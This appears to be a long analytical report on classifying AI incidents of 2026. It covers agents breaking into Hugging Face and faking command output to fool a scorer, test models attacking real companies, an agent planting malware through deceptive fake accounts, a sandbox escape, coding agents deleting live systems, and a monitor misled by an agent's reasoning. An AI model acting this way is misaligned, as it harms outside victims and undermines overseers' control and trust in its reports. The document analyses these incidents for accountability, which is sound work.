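About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. The ranking is still plausible because many agents already had a flag or had concluded that their task had no legitimate solution.

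The stricter scorer that the agents expected did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks without the attack by submitting the flag they had generated.

The change of motive affects the classification. Taking solutions is cheating on a test, while trying to fool the scorer is an attempt to corrupt the evidence that people use to judge a model. Better control of the answers might prevent the cheating but would not stop attempts to fool the scorer. The agents attempted this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, by replacing the real output of some commands with their own text. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, apparently meant for the automated scorer and not for human readers. A transcript is therefore sound evidence of an agent's actions only if the agent could not alter it or an independent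 record confirms it.

### Where the accounts still conflict

Hugging Face and OpenAI initially gave different accounts of the point of entry. Hugging Face's July disclosure begins with the malicious dataset and does not mention exposed user credentials. OpenAI's report begins with the credentials, which agents used before they uploaded any crafted dataset. The security company Elastic notes that Hugging Face clarified the technical route on 27 July, describing one flaw that disclosed files and another that ran code. The clarified route is close to OpenAI's version.

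The remaining difference is mostly over where the intrusion started. The flaws let the agents into the servers, but the agents needed an account to upload anything. They had tried to create accounts, and OpenAI has seen no sign that they succeeded, so the leaked credentials may well have been necessary too. The reports also differ on the number of credentials. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two that worked.

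In its August summary, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident. It also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. OpenAI did not publish a count of motives like the one above, so the outside investigators' account of the motive has more support.

OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The outside team found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and expected that a real scorer would have used similar transcripts. OpenAI may have missed these cases, or it may have been referring to a separate set of logs. Neither report explains the discrepancy, because they came out on the same day and the outside team had not seen OpenAI's in advance.

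### The argument over who was responsible

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used the wording many people will remember. There is a good case for putting the models first among the causes. They had an explicit rule about which flaw to use, and they broke through technical barriers at two companies. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack, and some of the models wrote that it was out of scope before continuing. For those agents, the act was misalignment rather than a mistake, and OpenAI itself uses the word "misaligned".

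The case for putting OpenAI first relies on facts the company has published. OpenAI let thousands of agents share a server that did not isolate them from each other, and it gave them tasks that may have had no solution. Staff saw the message board in May and again in June, and the company restarted the tests two days after finding that its server was under hostile control. OpenAI had software that monitors chains of thought but did not run it on these evaluations. It now says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate was made with hindsight and supports the company's argument that its new measures will work. However, OpenAI is also admitting that it did not use a type of safeguard that was available.

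This side also objects to saying that the models "went rogue", were "hyperfocused" or "set their sights on" OpenAI's network, because this language presents the software as the only party that acted and leaves out the people who restarted the tests. The last two phrases come from OpenAI's own posts. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* uses the heading "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted.

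The objection is right that the blame stays with the company, as it does with the firm whose tester forgot a setting. But it would go too far if it ruled out all descriptions of the agents' reasoning. "The agent wrote that the attack was out of scope and then continued" states a fact without attributing feelings to the software. There is less need for words such as "excitement" and "altruistic" in the outside report. They come partly from the agents' own phrasing, and a model selected many of the passages.

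Neither side's explanation is enough on its own. Some agents refused to join the attack although they had found the same message board on the same badly isolated server, so the environment does not fully explain what the others did. But OpenAI's choice of set-up greatly affected how often the behaviour occurred. In tests after the incident, the company found that models attacked infrastructure outside their task less than a hundredth as often when run with the instructions and harness from its commercial products.

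If cause and agency have separate codes, both findings can go into the record.

| Party | Part in the cause | What it chose and knew |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | Exploited flaws in the package server and at Hugging Face | Chose the crossing unasked; some had written that it was out of scope |
| OpenAI | Weak isolation, missing monitors, the restart on 7 July, and training that rewarded similar conduct | Did not choose the intrusion; some staff knew of earlier crossings |
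| ExploitGym's creators | Tasks that the specified flaw could not solve | Did not intend this, though they acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible |
| JFrog and Hugging Face | Flaws in their software | Apparently did not know of the flaws that the agents used in July |
| Some Hugging Face users | Credentials left in public | Probably carelessness |

The agents are harder to classify than their entry suggests, because they also gave each other orders. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped after noting that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated the message as authorisation and continued. The message came from an agent in the same set of evaluations, although the first agent's transcript alone makes it look as if an outsider had hijacked it. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate in other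 settings. "Model-initiated" is therefore the better code for the incident as a whole, but the record for the individual agent should also show that it had stopped and that another agent's instruction started it again.

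## Incidents where the way out was open, permitted or requested

The agents that broke into Hugging Face first had to exploit flaws in OpenAI's package server to reach the internet. In several other incidents from 2026, someone had left the internet connection open by mistake or had opened it on purpose. In another test, the testers told the model to break out.

### Open by mistake: the Irregular tests

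OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for models that had reached the internet when they should not have. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. All three happened in or alongside a test environment belonging to Irregular, the outside testing company. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, and Anthropic's prompt had wrongly told them all that they were in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the intrusions, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact before publishing.

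That search missed an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic added as the fourth in a longer assessment published on 9 September. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. The total is now four incidents and seven runs, each of which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it wrote about the outside systems | How the run ended |
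|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | They were part of the exercise | It used up its budget of tokens |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | They were real, but part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software registry | They were simulated | The session timed out |
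| Internal research model | Its target had shut down | They belonged to a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company | It stopped the attack |

The Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact of the three in the July report. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without success, then found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

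Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry. To open an account there, it needed an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. It tried to pay for a phone number with credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay with, then found a free email provider that the registry had not blocked. It took the 2026 date as a sign that the environment was staged. When security companies' scanners began to install the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise. One company's scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

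The environment automatically shut down the internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It scanned neighbouring addresses, assumed the machines there were other contestants' targets and broke into one of them. Late in the run it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

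In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which cut the target off and made the task impossible. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. It tried to abandon the task seven more times. Between attempts, it found a stranger's machine, used a password it discovered there to gain administrator access, and read one person's private information.

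### The same tester, three more developers

OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case on 4 August. Its models were also taking capture-the-flag tests at Irregular and had been given the same false assurance that they had no internet access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then used credentials it found to operate the site. The case is so close to the Opus 4.7 incident that the two companies' models may have been given the same exercise, though neither company says so.

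Meta's case became public a day later. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another firm and changed its internal systems. Meta attributed the access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". According to a Reuters report in The News, Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

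Both statements are about how the model got out. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive about an "autonomous attack" and questioned Meta's own sandboxing, its detection of unusual activity and its rules for reducing safeguards during tests. The OECD's monitor recorded the same event twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes a misconfigured model that "unintentionally accessed" another company's system and did no damage. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) instead describes a model that exploited a vulnerability and modified systems.

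Google's case took longer to become public. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May during an Irregular test, and that Google confirmed this only in September. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Willison (2026), the model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time once it determined that the company was real. Google had known about the intrusions since July but did not think they warranted disclosure, because the models had done no harm and had stopped.

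Anyone who compares models across incidents needs developers to report the cases in which a model stops. Otherwise, the public record will make models look more reckless than they are and understate how often testers leave a connection open.

The press also attributed an escape to Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K3 model, but the disclosure came from Frontier Security, an American research firm, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. The firm said that the model had bypassed a sandbox, which apparently relied on Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, AISI calls the firm's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and points out that users must configure the software themselves. Frontier Security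 said it had not meant to enable internet access.

On that evidence, the Kimi K3 case is probably an open-path crossing with no attack on anyone. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) still calls it an escape, though it notes that no direct harm occurred. It also places the tests in the UK, perhaps because the software is British. Another OECD entry says that Moonshot's model and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all "autonomously escaped". Of these, only the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face intrusion are known to have broken through a barrier to get out.

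### Open on purpose: the AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. AISI deliberately gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

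According to Willison's description of a diagram in AISI's technical report, the most serious sequence began when a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, and found a public project that it apparently mistook for one connected to its task. The agent submitted a change containing malicious code, then opened a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and endorse the change. It also emailed both the project's maintainers under invented identities. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second account's support, so that the two accounts would not look coordinated.

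A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, although the agent briefly had access to the sandbox where the suspicious member of the public was testing the code. AISI noticed the activity only on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had never before seen deception this severe aimed at a real person without prompting.

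AISI's own explanation gives the agents and the testers a share each:

- **Persistence:** the agent kept looking for a way to finish a hard task, and some of the routes it found involved deceiving people. Nobody had told it to deceive.
- **A misleading prompt:** in a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the task prompt so that the agent wrongly believed the only solution lay outside the intended scope.
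- **Open access and weak monitoring:** AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough. Nothing was watching the runs as they happened.
- **Missing instructions:** nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, or that they should not try to manipulate people.

AISI rejects the second item as a complete explanation. An agent that believes the only solution is out of scope has a reason to go there, but in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

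OpenAI, which received details from AISI, writes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. The permission to attack therefore covered the simulated range, but the permission to use the internet had no stated limits. An agent could have read the internet permission as allowing it to download almost anything, but it is much harder to read it as allowing the agent to plant malware in a stranger's project.

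GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. In one, it used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, tried to bypass account-recovery and request limits, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but the set-up did not work.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had disabled the filters and placed no network limits on them. That is a reasonable criticism of the set-up, but most of the agents did not attack real targets. Of the 122 runs, Mythos 5 had 43 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. If no run involved both, 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) included an unsanctioned action. AISI counted no unsanctioned actions in the other five models' 44 runs.

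These figures are unusually useful because they have a denominator, but the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs might have stayed within bounds if the first had. Some models may also have received more of the misconfigured prompts than others.

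Permitted access also caused trouble in OpenAI's training. Willison describes a report by Sydney Von Arx and colleagues on agents that had web access for what seemed to be research tasks. The agents worked out that they could edit public wikis, and exchanged thousands of messages there over several weeks. The Wikimedia Foundation later found edits by OpenAI agents on its own sites, along with failed attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool. The agents were allowed to read the web, but the same connection also let them write to wikis. A network rule that only turns web access on or off cannot allow reading while blocking writing.

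### Requested: the Mythos Preview test

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a test in which a model did break through a barrier. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the testers put Claude Mythos Preview in a restricted environment and told it to try to escape. The model developed an exploit that Anthropic called "moderately sophisticated" in its system card, the company's published report on the model, and used it to reach the internet. It then messaged the researcher in charge and posted details of the escape online.

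Tech Newsday writes that the model accessed the internet "without authorisation", which fits poorly with the instruction to escape. Because of that instruction, the exploit is evidence of the model's ability but not of a willingness to ignore limits.

The later steps need separate codes. The message to the researcher may have been requested, depending on the exact wording of the task, since a tester might well ask for a message as proof of success. The researcher's surprise at the email does not settle this, because a person can be surprised that a test succeeded. Publishing the details is harder to explain as part of an instruction to escape. Unless the testers asked for it, the model added this step itself, and it is arguably more worrying than the escape because other people can use a published exploit. A single entry for "escaped its sandbox" would combine the step that Anthropic ordered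 with any that the model added.

### How Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic blamed the Irregular incidents more on the test set-up than on the models' alignment. It argued that the models had received false information, believed it, and then done what a capture-the-flag exercise requires. It saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

A month later, on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shifted the emphasis, attributing the Irregular incidents and AISI's to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. The alignment issues were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought that the false statement about the internet had contributed, and it now asks testing partners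 to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is a rule that still applies if the connection turns out to be open. The old wording is only a factual claim, so an agent that finds it to be false may have no rule left to follow.

In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew the July judgement, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what Claude had written. It had since tested Claude's statements in several ways. The most informative was resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing the evidence it sees, and observe what it does.

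For Mythos 5, the researchers first showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, whereas the model's reasoning in the original run had clearly done so for about 1%. The researchers then returned to the point just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at roughly 45%. The model gave up its original route to the registry only when the edited evidence stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

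Opus 4.7 responded instead to statements that access was prohibited. Without any edits, it acted against the real company in about 69% of continuations. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the model had already identified the company as real. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, mostly reading and browsing. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

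The research model's decision to stop is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seemed in July. Anthropic wrote then that the pattern was "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but warned that three incidents were too few to be sure. When Anthropic later restarted the model from the moment it recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. Anthropic does not know whether it would have stopped later in the others.

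All these tests have limits. An edited transcript still contains the model's earlier attacks, so the model's continuation may partly just follow that pattern. Other AI models graded most of the results. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found hints that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts about the simulation. It calls that evidence weak because the tools can produce false descriptions. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

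The assessment also gives a cause that the July report did not mention. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had a few early training tasks meant to teach models to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding a model that accepts failure when something legitimately blocks its way. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy. It released the version trained without them, which staff found more usable. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct, although it found no single root cause. A separate Anthropic experiment links other misbehaviour to training tasks that reward cheating.

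Readers can give the September account more weight than the July one because it rests on more evidence and is less flattering to the company, but it still comes from the developer. Anthropic has agreed with METR on an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's review of 20 October is separate. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, so it does not provide the outside check on these incidents.

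### What a misconfiguration explains

Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The open connection was therefore a cause in the sense used here, and closing it would be the most reliable fix. But an open connection only determines what an agent can reach. The agent still has to choose a target, attack it, and decide what to do when the target looks real.

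The strongest evidence for treating these as separate questions comes from cases where the access stayed the same and the behaviour changed. In Anthropic's resampling, the route to the real company was equally open with or without the operator's note, but Opus 4.7 attacked often without the note and never with it. At AISI, seven models had the same access, and all the unsanctioned actions came from two of them. Comparing single incidents is less reliable. Gemini stopped at Irregular and Opus 4.7 did not, but they may have had different tasks, and the research model's 5.5% shows that one good ending is weak evidence of a model's usual behaviour.

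The testers' errors gave the models reasons to go looking, as well as access. Three of the four Anthropic incidents began after a model had lost its target or failed to get anywhere with it, and the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. In another resampling test, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the model was restarted near the point where it discovered that its target was down, it gave up within four turns every time. A working way to end the task might have prevented that incident even with the internet still open.

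"Misconfiguration" is therefore too broad to be a useful code. At Irregular, it covers a live connection and a false statement about that connection, and in the January incident also a broken command for giving up. At AISI, the connection was intentional and the misconfiguration was in the task prompt. Each fault needs a different fix and probably affects the model differently, so each should be recorded separately. Separate entries would also show when several incidents share a fault. If Irregular is right that Meta's incident came from the same problem as Anthropic's, that problem should be counted once as a root cause, but every company the models entered should be counted as a victim.

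### Coding intent when the belief is false

Opus 4.7's attack does not fit well as either a mistake or misalignment, the two categories used so far for a single harmful act. The model knew it was handling real people's data, so it had good reason to expect harm. But it seemed to think it had permission. When asked during the attack whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of samples. When then asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the authorisation did not.

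If the model abandons a belief at the first direct question, it had not examined that belief. Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless, which describes it better than either of the two categories. A person who enters a building because the door is unlocked, and assumes the owner would not mind, could also be called reckless.

Mythos 5 presents a different problem because its false belief was that the internet was not real. Publishing the package was a mistake if that belief was sincere and reasonable, but misalignment if it was a pretext. Anthropic's evidence points to something in between. The model could recognise real systems when it saw the evidence out of context, but it tended to explain the same evidence away while pursuing its plan. Anthropic did not find that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, but the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that the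 operators would not read its answer (27% of cases compared with 13%).

A useful test is whether the model would have acted differently with a true belief about its situation. Opus 4.7 mostly would have, since clear signs that it lacked permission stopped most of the attacks. Strong hints that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but hardly affected what it did, so its stated belief explains less of its behaviour. This weakens the case for coding the package incident as "unintentional", which seemed the better choice on the facts available in July. "Intentional" would still overstate the evidence, because the model mostly stopped when told unambiguously that the host was real.

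A record could avoid forcing this choice by listing four facts separately: what the model stated about its situation, what evidence it had, whether it checked, and whether it acted differently when someone reran the episode with better information. The first three can come from a transcript, but the fourth requires access to the model and something close to the original environment, which usually means the developer has to cooperate.

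The agent in AISI's test timed its second account's message so that readers would take it for independent support, which is good evidence that it meant to mislead whoever was reading. AISI cannot yet tell when, or how far, the agent understood that the readers were real people. A coder can therefore record that the agent planned to deceive, and mark as unknown whether it knew the readers were real.

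The model's stated belief can also mislead the people and programs that code incidents. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage or recklessness, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled it too. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, leaving only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Several incident collections use language models to judge intent from transcripts or screenshots. They could code each case twice, with and without the agent's explanation, and have a human review the cases where the two codes differ.

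## Disputes over who was responsible when AI tools in use caused damage

Developers had the transcripts of the test incidents and could often rerun the model. But when an AI tool causes damage in ordinary use, the operator, the vendor and sometimes an attacker each hold part of the evidence, and each has a stake in how the event is classified.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, some customers in mainland China could not use Cost Explorer, a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that shows customers what they spend. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

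Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default, but the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

These accounts differ mostly over whether to call the broad permissions or Kiro's choice of repair the cause. Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro carried out the deletion, and, as GeekWire points out, the original article already included the user-error explanation. Either narrower permissions or a smaller repair would have prevented the damage.

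Amazon's comparison with other tools is sound for the agent's permissions but not for how the deletion was chosen. An ordinary script deletes an environment because a person wrote an instruction that does so, intentionally or not. In this case the agent reportedly chose deletion from several possible repairs. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Companies grant such permissions assuming that a trained employee will decide how to use them. If an agent inherits them, the incident can defensibly be classified as "user error", because the agent used the engineer's access, or as "AI error", because the agent made the decision. The access log may not settle the classification, since it could show only the engineer's user account.

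It would be easier to assign responsibility if we knew whether the engineer saw the planned deletion before it ran. If the engineer read the plan and approved it, that was clearly a user error. If the engineer approved it without reading it closely, the engineer did what many users probably do. If the permissions let Kiro skip the approval request, the engineer may not have known about the plan at all. Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem, but its public statements do not say which of these happened.

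Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder argues that this "sits uneasily" with a pure user-error explanation, which is only partly convincing because a second reviewer also catches human errors. But the employees said that such changes normally already required a second person's approval, and that the engineers working with the AI tools had not needed it. Letting them proceed without approval was a decision about how to deploy agents, and "user error" does not describe it well.

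The dispute over a second outage was partly about which division of Amazon it had affected. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in the company. The denial did not address whether an AI tool had played a part.

A similar dispute followed in March over outages in Amazon's retail business. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note for an internal meeting mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" and listed new uses of generative AI among the contributing factors. Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The published evidence does not show whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to protect the company's image.

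Amazon said that only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which its own description makes hard to accept. The outdated wiki, the tool's inference, the engineer's trust in it and the systems that let the error spread all seem to have contributed. The Agent Incident Registry would probably code this as a human acting on an AI system's output, which is more informative than either side's label.

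### Replit and the deleted database

Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze in July 2025, and the argument over responsibility was brief. The customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an application with the agent, according to an interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin posted about the deletion as events unfolded. Masad replied that it was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem.

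The technical faults at Replit and Amazon were similar. Both agents could delete a live system, apparently without needing anyone else's approval. Both companies responded by changing the systems around the agents. Fortune (2025) lists Replit's changes as automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery, and a planning-only mode.

The labels probably differed in large part because of who the user was. Lemkin was a paying customer with an audience, and the agent had acted against his explicit order. Replit also ran both the agent and the database, so it could not easily blame someone else's configuration. At Amazon, the user was an employee, who was unlikely to contradict the company in public.

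Some responsibility could still fall on Lemkin for trusting an agent with live data. In posts quoted by The Stack, he called Replit "a tool, with flaws like every tool", but asked how anyone could use it in production if it ignored orders. His question is reasonable, because a customer would not learn from a warning about agents making mistakes that an explicit freeze is not technically enforced.

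The agent's own explanations are poor evidence. It told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but in a later post, reproduced by LatestLY, he said the restore had worked. Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had made the claim up or did not know about the recovery options. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it "panicked instead of thinking", and the agent rated the damage at 95 out of 100. It made these statements after the deletion, in answer to questions. If it was wrong about whether the database could be restored, there is little reason to trust its account of why it ran the command.

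The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) states that the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error", a motive that the public evidence cannot establish. It also gives permanent data loss as a reason for calling the event an incident, although the data was successfully restored. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes the outage to Kiro's "malfunction" and calls the tool's autonomous actions central, while acknowledging that Amazon blamed user error.

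### Claude and the spying campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

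The attackers operated the agent themselves, so the case is more like the employee's order at the parcel company than the planted text. The argument since then has been about how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and developing an exploit, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving its use.

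The 80-90% figure means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of, and Anthropic has described this in three ways. Its full report refers to tactical work, while its summary post refers to "80-90% of the campaign". Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Congress that the group had automated that share of work "that previously required humans" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

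In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. If that took weeks, Claude could have done 90% of the tactical work but a much smaller share of the total labour. Klein estimated that the operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude, and said that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

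Critics focused on the lack of published evidence:

- **Kevin Beaumont**, a security researcher, told his followers that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. He also said that the techniques were off-the-shelf. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately.
- **Jen Easterly**, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for the disclosure but wrote that outsiders still did not know how often humans had intervened or which tasks AI had really accelerated.
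- **Dan Tentler**, a security company founder, doubted that attackers could get cooperation from a model that refuses other users, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.
- **Daniel Card**, another researcher, called the report a "marketing stunt" in a post quoted by heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

Easterly's objection is the most useful for classification because it identifies which facts are missing. The role-play and the divided tasks may answer Tentler's objection, although nobody can judge how well they worked without seeing the prompts. Marketing is a plausible motive, since a report of this kind advertises the model's ability. But the report also says that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, which an advertisement would be unlikely to include. Anthropic also had a policy interest, because Graham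 used his testimony to argue for keeping advanced chips from China.

Anthropic first overstated the operation's speed, writing in its summary post that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second".

Officials and specialists still differ on how autonomous the operation was. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". At the hearing three weeks later, Graham called it "largely autonomous" under oath, and the security trainer Rob Lee also adopted that description in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. The oath made a false statement riskier for Graham, but it did not make the underlying logs public.

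Claude's exact share of the work matters less for classifying agency than the decisions the humans made. According to Anthropic, the attackers chose the targets and approved the move to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data. They therefore decided which boundaries to cross, whether Claude did half of the remaining work or nearly all of it. An incident record should list the degree of automation in a separate field, because it helps defenders estimate how many attacks a small group can run at once.

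To support the attribution to China, Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and activity that took place during office hours and paused on a Chinese holiday. He also said he could not disclose everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would choose a closely watched American model, and suggested that it might have wanted attention. Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to test either view.

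### The Alibaba research agent

In March 2026, the Axios article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* brought wide attention to a few paragraphs in *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical paper by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper describes how they built an agent called ROME, and its section on safety data recounts the incident.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. When the violations recurred across several runs, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the logs showed the agent starting the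 relevant steps. The agent had not been prompted to take these steps, and its tasks did not require them.

In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection from inside the network that lets an outside computer send commands into it. The paper also reports that the agent diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. The paper calls both behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training with rewards.

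The timestamps are good evidence that the traffic came from the agent's sessions, but weaker evidence that the model planned it. In a discussion that sfv started on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested that the agent could have installed a malicious software package. The commenter pointed out that a reverse tunnel would be of little use to an agent already inside Alibaba Cloud but very useful to an outside attacker. A malicious package would produce the same match between the agent's tool use and the traffic, because the agent would have started the installation.

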